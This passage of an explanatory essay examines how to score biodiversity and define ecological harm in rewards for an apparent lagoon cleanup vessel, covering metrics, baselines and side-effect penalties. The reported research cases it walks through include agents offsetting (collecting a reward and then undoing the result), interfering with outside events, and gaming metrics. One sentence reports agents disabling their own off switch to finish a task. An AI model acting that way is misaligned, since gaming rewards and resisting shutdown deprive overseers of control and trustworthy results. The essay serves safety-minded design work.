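One refinement accounts for similarity between species. The designer gives each pair a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, based on their evolutionary relatedness or their way of life, and replaces λ with Σ Zᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over all pairs, including each species with itself. Two equally common mussel species with a similarity of 0.9 then count as 1.05 effective species, while an equally common mussel and seahorse with a similarity of 0.1 count as 1.82. This suits a designer who values variety in evolutionary history or ecological function. But the measure still uses each species' share of the total rather than its absolute numbers, so killing common animals can raise it.

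Intactness measures do better on that score because they compare each species with its own abundance in a reference community. In a simple version, rᵢ is the reference abundance of species i, nᵢ is its present abundance, and S_ref is the number of species in the reference:

I = (1/S_ref) Σ min(nᵢ/rᵢ, 1)

Foreign species aren't in the reference, so they add nothing. The cap at 1 stops a surplus of one species from offsetting the loss of another. Without it, doubling the most common species to 140 would exactly cancel the disappearance of the rarest.

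With the original seabed as the reference, the measures compare as follows:

| Change | Animals | D₀ (richness) | D₁ | D₂ | Intactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 2.56 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 30 of the commonest species die | 70 | 5 | 3.16 | 2.52 | 0.91 |
| Three foreign species arrive, one animal each | 103 | 8 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 1.00 |
| The rarest species disappears | 99 | 4 | 2.44 | 1.87 | 0.80 |

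Intactness is the only measure here that falls when animals die and doesn't rise when foreign ones arrive. But the score depends heavily on the choice of reference state, and the formula gives every species the same weight. In this example, the death of the only animal of the rarest species lowers the score by 0.20, as much as the death of all 70 animals of the most common species. The score drops just as much if a camera misses that one rare animal, so a designer would need larger samples or would have to group the rare species together. The score also stays at 1.00 while the foreign species settle in and falls only once they start to displace native ones, so invaders need a separate penalty.

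### Extinction risk as a score

A group that cares most about preventing extinctions can weight species by extinction risk. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List sorts species into six classes: Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered and Extinct. The Red List Index combines the classes for a group of species into one number. Each species scores from 0 for Least Concern to 5 for Extinct. To calculate the index, divide the total score by the highest possible total, then subtract the result from 1. With ten species the highest total is 50, so moving one species by one class changes the index by 0.02.

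Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, argued that making this index a policy target could change where conservation effort goes and how assessors carry out the assessments, which would undermine the index as a source of information. Effort could shift because moving a bird from Near Threatened to Least Concern earns the same 0.02 as moving one from Critically Endangered to Endangered, so an organisation judged on the index would look for the cheapest step. The index could also rise without any change in the bird populations if assessors judged a borderline case leniently. Newton wanted systems in place to prevent such manipulation. For a cleanup agent, an obvious precaution is to keep the program that steers the vessel from also controlling the count that determines its reward.

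### CAPTAIN and its changing objectives

CAPTAIN is a reinforcement learning planner that chooses which areas to protect. Its developers trained it on several objectives in the same kind of simulated world, which shows how much depends on the measure. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes a landscape in which human disturbance increases and the climate changes. The planner can protect one unit of land or sea at each step until its budget runs out. Its standard reward is the total value of the species that haven't gone extinct. If every species has the same value, maximising this reward means minimising extinctions. The developers could also value species by market price, or ignore species and reward only the amount of area protected.

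Over 250 simulations, the policy trained on the species objective saved 26% more species than random protection. The policy trained on the economic objective protected a few valuable species well but cut species losses by only 10.9%. The policy trained on the area objective protected 27.6% more cells by buying the cheapest ones, but lost 13.6% more species on average than random protection. Results for the economic and area policies varied so much between simulations that their species losses did not differ significantly from random. A planner can therefore protect over a quarter more land without reliably benefiting species, though this result doesn't establish that maximising area harms them. Similarly, rewarding a cleanup boat for square metres cleaned would encourage it to stay in open water that is easy to clean.

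In a simulation that Silvestro and colleagues examined closely, the species policy protected units whose species complemented one another, rather than simply those with the most species. A fleet's reward can easily count shared species more than once if it adds up a score for each vessel's patch. If two coves each contain the same ten species, adding their richness gives 20, though the pair holds only ten. A fleet reward should therefore calculate diversity over the whole harbour.

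The 2026 version of CAPTAIN plans restoration using a reward that combines carbon, cost and biodiversity. The biodiversity term takes the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells and multiplies it by a weight of 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64, depending on the species' risk class. Having 30% of a Least Concern species in restored cells contributes 0.0025, while the same share of a Critically Endangered species contributes 0.1587. The planner also receives full credit for any risk class that contains no species. The program counts vanished species in the highest class, so extinction can't empty that class and earn the credit.

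The share can rise when individuals outside the restored cells die, which would matter more for a robot than for a planner. Suppose 40 of a species' 100 individuals live in restored cells, giving a share of 0.4. If 50 of the other 60 die, the share rises to 0.8. CAPTAIN can only choose cells to restore, so it cannot directly cause those deaths, but a machine that digs in sediment might. Dividing by a fixed reference population would keep such deaths from raising the share.

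Silvestro and colleagues trained five policies with different weights and tested them on 100 simulations of 500 species each. With all the non-cost weight on carbon, stored carbon rose by 24% and about 30% of species moved to a safer class. Shifting a fifth of that weight to biodiversity raised the share of species that moved to a safer class to over 70%. With all of the weight on biodiversity, stored carbon rose by 11%. It is encouraging that a small ecological term can have a large effect, but the test favors the policies because the simulation lowers a species' risk class partly according to how much of its natural range lies in restored cells, which is close to what the reward already measures. A count of surviving animals would have been a more independent check.

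### England's habitat metric as a target

Species counts are expensive, so regulators often measure habitat instead. Since February 2024, most new developments in England have had to show a gain of at least 10% in "biodiversity units", a requirement known as Biodiversity Net Gain. Developers can create habitat themselves or buy units from landowners, which makes this a measure that people now have money riding on. For an existing habitat the formula is

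units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Each habitat's distinctiveness comes from a fixed list and runs from 2 (low) to 8 (very high). An ecologist judges condition on site and scores it 1 (poor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (good). Strategic significance is 1 unless the habitat serves a local nature plan. A hectare of grassland of medium distinctiveness (4) therefore scores 4 units in poor condition and 12 in good.

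*England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) compared these units with long-term species records from 24 sites. Places with more units had more plant species, and their plants had smaller ranges and had declined more in the past. The number of threatened plant species showed no relationship with the number of units, and neither did any of the five bird measures or five butterfly measures.

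Even the plant effects were small. Each extra unit was associated with about 1% more plant species. Neutral grassland plots averaged 13.9 species, so a 10% gain on a hectare with 12 units would correspond to roughly a sixth of a species per plot. This comparison is between different places, so it doesn't prove what would happen if one place improved. Part of the association with plants is also expected by construction, because the distinctiveness scores draw on data closely related to plant ranges.

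The result for animals is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Marshall and colleagues had plant records from 23 sites but butterfly records from 13 and bird records from only eight, so they could have missed a real relationship. They acknowledge this and note that the bird results leaned in the expected directions. Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025), in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, reached a similar conclusion for invertebrates after testing richness, abundance and community composition. With two studies of different animals, it is hard to attribute the whole mismatch to a small sample. Agile Initiative's *Metrics based on habitat area and condition are poor proxies*, a summary of an earlier version of the invertebrate work, recommends species surveys alongside the metric.

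The only plots in Marshall and colleagues' study with more than one Red Listed plant species were in a wheat field at Rothamsted, a research station where one experiment has gone without herbicide since 1968. Yet the metric gives all cropland the same low condition score, as the University of Cambridge noted when announcing the findings. The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) accepts habitat as a reasonable proxy but criticises the metric for taking too little account of a habitat's location and connections. A cleanup agent's map would have the same weakness if it scored a seagrass patch by size and condition but ignored the channel through which young fish reach it.

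The formula also affects which habitats people have reason to create. *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats* (Miles, Duffus and colleagues, 2025) calculated the units from turning a hectare of cropland into each of 131 combinations of habitat and condition, and found that 54 produced a loss. Grassland and scrub tended to gain units, while woodland and wetland often lost them. The losses almost always came from the discounts on future habitat, which are 3.5% for each year it takes to mature and a further reduction for difficulty. Moderate-condition lowland woodland starts at 6 × 2 = 12 units, against 2 for the cropland. A 30-year wait would cut the 12 to about 4, and in the paper's calculation the woodland ends up worth less than the cropland.

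The discounts make good habitat expensive to replace, which discourages developers from destroying it. Miles and colleagues count this as a success, but the same discounts also discourage landowners from creating good habitat. The study had no price data, so it can't show which habitat is most profitable. Early market reports fit the pattern, though, since almost half the promised area is a single type of neutral grassland. The discount factor γ has a comparable effect on an agent, which will collect a bag of bottles rather than help a seagrass bed that takes years to recover.

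### How errors in a score turn into gains

Assessing habitat condition requires human judgement, and mistakes don't simply average out. Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues (2025), in *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, showed 155 ecologists photographs and videos of four habitats in good or poor condition. The ecologists generally recognised poor condition more reliably than good. Salamanca Leon and colleagues then used the error rates in simulations of 10,000 parcels, each assessed twice. For two types of grassland, the average reported gain exceeded 10% even though the grassland was in good condition throughout.

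The bias comes from measuring change in percentages. Suppose a habitat's true condition stays at 3, and an ecologist has an even chance of scoring it 3 or 2 on each visit. A change from 3 to 2 is a loss of 33%, but a change from 2 to 3 is a gain of 50%. Each happens a quarter of the time, so the average is a gain of about 4%. If half of the errors are by two levels instead of one, the average gain is about 22%.

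Field visits may well produce fewer errors than photographs, and many people in the test said they would need to see the site. But the arithmetic applies to any noisy score, including one from a robot's camera. Rewarding the change in points instead of the percentage change would remove this bias when the true condition stays the same, though an agent could still learn to make the first reading low.

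### What a robot can sense, and how late

An agent can use these measures only if it has the data to calculate them. *An African perspective to biodiversity conservation in the twenty-first century* describes robots that monitor populations of all kinds of species as a future technology. Current sensors can collect some of the data, at very different speeds.

Cameras are the fastest option. A detection program can label a bird or a jellyfish within a fraction of a second, early enough for the boat to turn away. But it can only label what is visible, so it misses most life in murky water and much of the neuston, which includes many small or transparent animals. A camera over the net can count bycatch, but only after the animals are caught.

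Underwater microphones pick up dolphins, some fish and the crackle of snapping shrimp. A program can recognise a call in seconds, but it may take weeks of recordings to establish a change in how busy a reef sounds. Hearing no animals is weak evidence that none are there, especially when the vessel's thrusters are running.

Environmental DNA is genetic material that organisms shed into the water in skin, slime and waste. A robot can pump water through a filter, and a laboratory then copies marker genes from the sample, sequences them and matches them to a library of known species. One sample can reveal species that cameras miss, but the results usually take days or weeks. Portable tests for a single species can take about an hour. The DNA may have drifted in from elsewhere or come from a dead animal. It also gives only a rough estimate of how many of each species are present, so it suits richness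 better than intactness.

Discounting reduces the weight of late penalties. With one-second steps and the catamaran's γ of 0.99, a penalty that arrives a minute late keeps about 55% of its weight, and one that arrives an hour late keeps almost none. The designer can store late results and credit them to the steps that caused them, but can rarely tell from a water sample which of a day's manoeuvres did the damage. Late signals are more useful for updating the map the vessels plan with, or for judging a policy at the end of a season.

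CAPTAIN provides some evidence that frequent rough data can be good enough. Its planner saved 26% more species than random protection when it received full counts at every step, and 24.9% more when it received lists of species present, with errors typical of volunteer surveys. With a single perfect survey at the start, it saved 20% more. The simulated errors may be less harmful than a robot's, though, because a camera that can't detect transparent animals will miss them on every trip.

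The table matches the values from the harbour's debate to measures and signals. The delays are rough.

| What people value | Measure that suits it | Signal and delay | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient animals not suffering | animals injured or killed, weighted by species | cameras ahead and over the net; seconds to minutes | injuries out of view |
| Every living thing | deaths of all organisms, estimated from samples of the catch | microscope or laboratory; hours to days | most microscopic life |
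| Native species and their community | capped intactness, with extra weight for species at risk | repeated cameras and dives, with DNA for species lists; days to years | depends on the reference; slow to register invaders |
| Variety of life for its own sake | Hill numbers for native species, with similarity, alongside total abundance | same surveys; days to months | killing common animals can raise it |
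| Places left to run themselves | area and time that the vessels disturb | the vessel's own log; immediate | ecological collapse without human contact |
| Benefits to people | litter on beaches, safe moorings, fish catches | cameras and harbour records; minutes to a season | species nobody uses |

For the seagrass goal, the harbour group could have divers measure the area of living seagrass and how intact its native animal community is twice a year. The vessels can't learn to steer from two readings a year, so their step-by-step reward would need a stand-in measured more often, such as a penalty for each second that a propeller runs over the bed. If the vessels' total penalty falls all summer and the divers still find less seagrass in the autumn, the group should change the penalty.

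## Defining harm to an ecosystem

If the seagrass has shrunk by autumn, the vessels may have damaged it, but a hot summer could have done the same. If it has grown, it might have grown faster without them. To call either result harm, somebody has to choose a baseline, the state of the world to measure the change against.

### Four baselines for one lagoon

Suppose a lagoon had 100 hectares of seagrass before sewage and litter polluted it, and 40 hectares when a cleanup vessel began work. A new treatment plant has made the water clearer, so without the vessel the seagrass would have spread to 46 hectares within five years. The lagoon's management plan aims for 60 hectares. With the vessel, the seagrass reaches 43.

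| Baseline | Seagrass in the baseline | What 43 hectares looks like |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start | 40 ha | gain of 3 |
| What would have happened had the vessel done nothing | 46 ha | loss of 3 |
| State before pollution | 100 ha | shortfall of 57 |
| Target state | 60 ha | shortfall of 17 |

A start-state baseline makes the vessel look harmless, because natural recovery hides the damage. It can also penalise recovery. If the penalty counts change in either direction, the agent scores best when the lagoon stays at 40 hectares. The same problem arises with natural succession. Reeds slowly take over shallow water as silt builds up, and an agent penalised for every departure from the first day's map would gain by cutting them back.

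The do-nothing baseline is the only one here that separates the vessel's effect from everything else that happened, but nobody can observe it. It can also set a very low standard. If a lagoon was going to lose all its seagrass anyway, a vessel could plough up the bed without penalty.

Using the state before pollution as the baseline keeps old damage from being treated as normal. But records from that time are often poor, and some of the species may not survive in today's warmer water. This baseline also penalizes the vessel for 57 missing hectares when it is responsible for three. A target of 60 hectares can allow for the present climate, but the vessel's share of a 17-hectare shortfall would still be unknown. If the bed grew to 70 hectares, a penalty for falling short of the target would let the vessel destroy ten of them without penalty.

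The exact baseline often affects the agent's decisions less than whether the lagoon is above or below it. While the bed is smaller than 60 hectares, a penalty proportional to the shortfall favours the same actions whether the baseline is 60 or 100. The extra 40 hectares add a constant penalty, which the agent can avoid only if it can end the episode early. A baseline of 40 changes decisions because the vessel can then waste all six hectares of natural recovery without losing reward.

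### A general penalty for side effects

Reinforcement learning researchers face the same choice when they try to stop an agent from breaking things that nobody thought to list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β × d(s_next; b_next)

Here r is the task reward, s_next is the state that follows the action, and b_next is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation measure d gives how far apart those two states are, and β is the weight on that difference. β is supposed to separate intended effects from side effects. The large reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small reward for saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

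One measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return from the current state s to the baseline state b. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γ_r to the power N if the fastest route takes N steps, where γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1, and 0 if there is no route. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s, b). It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

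Relative reachability looks at all n possible states x instead:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/n) Σₓ max( R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

The deviation is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, ignoring any states that have become easier to reach. Suppose a patch of lagoon floor can be dense seagrass, sparse seagrass, algae or bare mud. From sparse seagrass, all four conditions are reachable given enough time, because waiting counts as a policy and seagrass spreads by itself. If a dragged net tears out the roots and no seagrass can return, two of the four conditions become unreachable and the deviation is 0.5. With β at 30, the penalty would be 15, which outweighs a reward of 10 for a bottle.

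Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with a set of K auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things that someone might want done:

d_AU(s; b) = (1/K) Σₖ | Vₖ(b) − Vₖ(s) |

Vₖ(s) is the highest total reward the agent can obtain from state s under auxiliary function k. The measure uses an absolute value, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

### The gridworld experiments

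Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. In one room, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With a start-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would be lost once the customer ate it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A cleanup agent with the same penalty would have a reason to stop herons from eating fish, since that also changes the starting state.

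The unreachability penalty did not cause interference, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. A lagoon never returns to exactly the same state either, so a designer would have to group its states into broad conditions before this penalty could affect the agent's behavior.

In another room, a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earns 50 for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the do-nothing baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several of the penalties, the agent lifted the vase, took the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. A cleanup vessel would be offsetting if it hauled out a drifting net, collected the reward and threw the net back, because the net is still in the lagoon in the do-nothing baseline.

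A stepwise baseline removes this incentive by comparing the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, an intact vase is the default. To catch delayed effects, the method also forecasts what would follow from each state if the agent stayed idle, and compares the results.

The last of these rooms has a box in the way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable, so the unreachability penalty was the same for each, and the agent pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. With the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties, the agent took the longer route, because a box in a corner rules out many more states.

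Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests, but with two advantages that the designer of a cleanup agent for a lagoon would not have. The program had a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues chose β from eight values using a hidden score for the behaviour they wanted.

Two years later, much of the same team found a fault in the stepwise baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A vessel that opened a sluice gate to reach some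 litter would likewise have no reason to shut it. The paper recommends running the do-nothing case from the start of the episode, even though this can reintroduce offsetting.

It also turns the penalty into a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, counting only tasks that would have been achievable by default. In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, agents without this reward caused two side effects per episode, agents with an exact version of it caused none, and agents with a neural-network approximation averaged 0.53. With three boxes, which still involves far fewer states than a harbour, the exact version ran out of memory, and the approximation cut side effects from 3 to 1.04.

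### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a more dynamic environment, SafeLife. This test suite is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and it can disturb them just by coming close. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

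AUP did best in the task where new cells kept appearing at random, earning 111% of a standard agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. In an easier building task without random cells, it caused 28% of the standard agent's side effects. That figure rose to 63% in a more crowded version, where AUP also earned less reward, and to about 75% in a task of removing cells. An agent penalized for any change from the starting state did less damage than AUP in the crowded and removal tasks, but when new cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. A lagoon is more like that task than the static ones, because things grow and die there whatever the vessel does.

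The weight on the penalty made a large difference. A separate set of runs on the easier building task gave these averages:

| Final weight on the penalty | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At the lowest weight, the agent avoided almost half of the damage while giving up about 2% of the reward, but at the highest weight it stopped moving. A vessel that stayed moored would also have a perfect side-effect score, so the score means little unless it is reported with the amount of litter collected.

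### What later work added

Researchers have since applied the ideas from the gridworld and SafeLife experiments to programs that use language models to operate software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this work to earlier reachability penalties and to agents that learn which actions are reversible from the order of their observations. In the simulation reported in *CASEL* (2026), concentrating checks on consequential and hard-to-reverse actions roughly halved severe side effects, compared with checking the actions the agent was least sure of. *RLVP* (2026) reproduced the problem of the agent that stops moving. Training on a penalty alone, with no task reward, reduced success to zero in every run.

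In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the penalty's weight during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. If the divers' survey were the only evidence of harm, the weight would change twice a year.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, which would directly help a recovering lagoon because improvements incur no penalty. However, in an extra test by Krakovna and colleagues using the do-nothing baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled their own off switch to finish the task, while agents penalised for change in both directions left the switch alone.

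### Which changes matter

A designer who uses a general penalty for impact still has to make judgments about values. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) shows this with an absurd case in which an agent calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Any useful measure has to leave out most physical changes, and choosing which ones requires a view of what people care about.

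*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for output and penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no change to the penalty's weight corrects this. A cleanup agent penalised for the number of organisms it disturbs could similarly cross the last bed of a rare clam to avoid a bloom of common algae.

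*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task reward preserve what the agent itself can do, and *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task reward the same way. If a vessel's auxiliary rewards depend only on what its camera sees, a crab buried in the mud can die without changing any of them. For the penalty to account for harm to seagrass and crabs, the designer must include them in the state and write auxiliary rewards that depend on them.

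### Delays, thresholds and missing species

Suppose each pass over a 40-hectare bed destroys 0.01 hectares, and the bed collapses below 32 hectares because too few roots remain to hold the mud. A penalty based on the area destroyed is the same small amount for every pass. If the penalty is instead based on a model that includes the threshold, nearly all of the penalty for the collapse is assigned to pass 801, so the agent stops after 800 passes and leaves the bed at exactly 32 hectares.

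Then a storm that the model did not predict removes one more hectare and the bed collapses. The stepwise baseline does not penalize the vessel for this, because by then the bed would collapse even if the vessel did nothing. A do-nothing baseline that runs from the first day penalizes it for the whole loss, since a 40-hectare bed would have survived the storm. A baseline that starts at deployment is therefore much safer for slow and cumulative damage. Offsetting is a smaller danger for a cleanup vessel than for the agent with the vase, provided that the vessel cannot gain reward by putting litter back.

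Species missing from the model are harder to deal with. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) assume that designers will overlook some effects, such as a robot dirtying a rug as it pushes a box across it. The robot learns a penalty from people's feedback or its own exploration, then makes a new plan that may reduce task performance only by a set amount. The method works only if the effects appear immediately and the description of the state is detailed enough to predict them. It could teach a vessel to avoid stirring up mud, but not to avoid killing larvae if nobody notices the loss until the next year.

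Another option in the same paper is to change the surroundings instead of the agent. In the lagoon, harbour staff could place a floating boom so that litter gathers over bare mud. The vessel would then not need to cross the seagrass, even if its program contained no information about seagrass.

### Estimating what would have happened

Doing nothing is not always safe or even well defined. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. A vessel that cuts its motors in a current may drift onto a reef. If a stepwise baseline includes that wreck, any smaller damage looks like an improvement. For a vessel under way, "return to the mooring by the marked channel" would be a better default than "no thrust".

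Even with a sensible default, no simulator can reliably predict a whole lagoon. Ecologists often use a similar, undisturbed place for comparison. If seagrass in a neighbouring lagoon without vessels grew by 15% in the same five years, then 40 hectares would have become 46, which could explain the earlier estimate of a three-hectare loss. But if growth in several neighbouring lagoons ranged from 5% to 25%, the do-nothing figure could be anything from 42 to 50 hectares, and the vessel's effect anything from a gain of one hectare to a loss of seven.

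A single simulated future does not show this uncertainty. Small disturbances can also send a simulated ecosystem down a completely different path, so almost every action seems to have a large effect. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaging over disturbances that the agent did not cause. They knew of no working version in 2021. However, the method is close to how ecologists use several comparison sites, and it seems the most promising approach for a lagoon.

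### Losses that cannot be undone

A torn seagrass bed may regrow, but an extinct species will not come back. The discount factor γ_r determines how differently a reachability penalty treats these two losses. Suppose a bed takes five years, or 1,825 daily steps, to regrow. Its reachability is 1 with no discount, about 0.83 with γ_r at 0.9999, and about 0.16 at 0.999. An extinct species has a reachability of 0 in every case. The penalty is one minus reachability, so the five-year loss receives no penalty without a discount. With γ_r at 0.999, its penalty is about 0.84, close to the penalty of 1 for a permanent loss.

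Relative reachability can penalize later extinctions much less than earlier ones because it gives every state equal weight. If a lagoon's state records only which species are present, and lost species can't return, each extinction puts half of the remaining combinations out of reach. The penalty is 0.5 for the first extinction, 0.25 for the second, and less than 0.001 for the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would help. A simpler solution is to use attainable utility with one auxiliary reward per species, scaled to be worth 1 as long as the species can persist. Each extinction among n species then carries a penalty of 1/n, and the designer can add weight for species found nowhere else.

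The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a separate reason for caution in 1974. They showed that when an action is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the option open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. A comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this value out.

Suppose that removing a heap of old nets from the seabed is worth 10 now, but there is a 40% chance that a rare sponge lives on the heap, and losing it would subtract 20. Removing the nets today is worth 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2 on average, which is better than never removing them. But a DNA survey could show within a year whether the sponge is there. Waiting lowers the value of removal to 8, because the nets go on trapping fish. There is a 60% chance that the survey finds no sponge and the vessel removes the nets. Otherwise, the vessel leaves them alone. Waiting is therefore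 worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average, more than twice as much as acting now.

The result depends on the survey, because without it a year's delay only reduces the value of removal. Leaving litter in place can also cause irreversible harm, since a turtle may drown in a net and a plastic crate may break into fragments that no vessel can collect. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports waiting only when removal rules out more future options than delay does.

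Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, reached a similar conclusion for artificial agents. Their agent acts on its best guess about the objective until a person reveals the true one, which happens with probability p at each step. The best policy maximises the expected reward minus p/(1 − p) times the loss in future value compared with doing nothing. If the person reveals the true objective after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight on this loss is about 0.11. If it takes 100 steps on average, the weight is about 0.01, and it approaches zero as the expected wait grows. As with the nets on the seabed, keeping options open is useful only if someone will come back with better information and use it.

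### Counterfactual accounts of harm

The penalties above measure differences between states. Philosophers and computer scientists have also tried to define harm itself, usually as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put this into a formula:

h = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max( 0, U(y*) − U(y) )

Here y is the actual outcome and U measures how good an outcome is. The sum covers each outcome y* that could have followed from a default action, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. An agent can then maximise U − λh, where λ is the extra weight it gives to avoiding harm.

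Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment also has 80% survival, but it cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. With λ at 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.7. Two ways of cutting turtles out of a net could differ in the same way, and we couldn't detect the difference by counting survivors.

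The formula was written for a person, who can be better or worse off. For an ecosystem, the designer has to define U, which means taking a side in the old disagreement over whether to value individual organisms or the whole. If a vessel kills ten gulls and saves ten others, the colony stays the same size, so the harm is zero when U measures the colony. If U counts each gull, the vessel did ten units of harm and ten of benefit, and any positive λ makes the total negative.

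Estimating h is also difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same animal otherwise. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), which studies programs that help experts make predictions, finds that researchers can estimate or bound average harm from observational data only under certain assumptions.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm by comparison with a default action. A doctor who follows the guidelines may give a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm under this definition. The same would happen if the vessel's default were the harbour's approved operating procedure, because animals killed under that procedure would never count as harmed.

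Beckers and colleagues instead define harm relative to a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. In the lagoon, the vessel left 43 hectares where there could have been 46. The vessel only failed to provide a benefit if the default is the 40 hectares at the start, but it did harm if the lagoon was entitled to its recovery. The definition leaves the choice of default open, which Beckers and colleagues see as a strength because it shows exactly where people disagree.

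The account by Beckers and colleagues also handles cases in which a simple comparison with doing nothing fails. If a vessel ploughs up a seagrass bed that a dredger would have removed the next day, the bed is gone either way, so by that comparison the vessel did no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the dredger did not destroy the bed. Given that fact, the bed would have survived without the vessel, so the vessel harmed it.

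Comparing each vessel only with its own inaction can miss harm done by a fleet. Suppose a bed dies if it loses more than 10% of its shoots, and each of three vessels cuts 6%. The total loss is 18%, and it would still have been 12% if any one vessel had done nothing. This comparison attributes the bed's death to none of the vessels, while the causal definition attributes it to any two of them together. For a fleet reward, the do-nothing case should therefore remove the whole fleet at once.

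### Thresholds in law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/35/CE* (2004), known as the Environmental Liability Directive, sets a legal threshold for damage to protected species and natural habitats. The damage must have significant adverse effects on reaching or maintaining a favourable conservation status, judged against the "baseline condition". This is an estimate of the condition that would have existed at the time if the damage had not occurred, which is close to the do-nothing baseline.

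In the directive's first annex, the European Parliament and Council require measurable data, such as the number of individuals and their density, and attention to a habitat's capacity for natural regeneration. Authorities can disregard losses smaller than normal natural fluctuations and damage that will soon repair itself. Some effects that authorities identified and permitted in advance don't count either. These rules are sensible for deciding who pays for restoration, but a reward function that copied them would give no weight to unprotected neuston or to any death covered by a permit.

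The proposed crime of ecocide has a far higher threshold. Stop Ecocide's *June 2021* (2021) presents the definition that an expert panel drafted for the International Criminal Court's statute. The definition covers unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge that they are substantially likely to cause severe damage that is also either widespread or long-term. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. "Long-term" damage is irreversible or beyond natural recovery within a reasonable time, a criterion that resembles a reachability test with a deadline. The definition of "widespread" quoted by Inside Climate News includes damage to an entire ecosystem, so damage to a whole lagoon, even a small one, could in principle count as widespread.

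Opinio Juris' *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of "Ecocide" (That Isn't)* (2021) objects that awareness of a "substantial likelihood" is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, since the court's usual standard requires near certainty. The lower standard is more useful for a machine because a designer can turn it into a maximum acceptable probability of severe damage. This maximum would work better as a hard limit than as a term in the reward. A harbour vessel's ordinary actions would almost never come near the limit, so it can't guide everyday steering.

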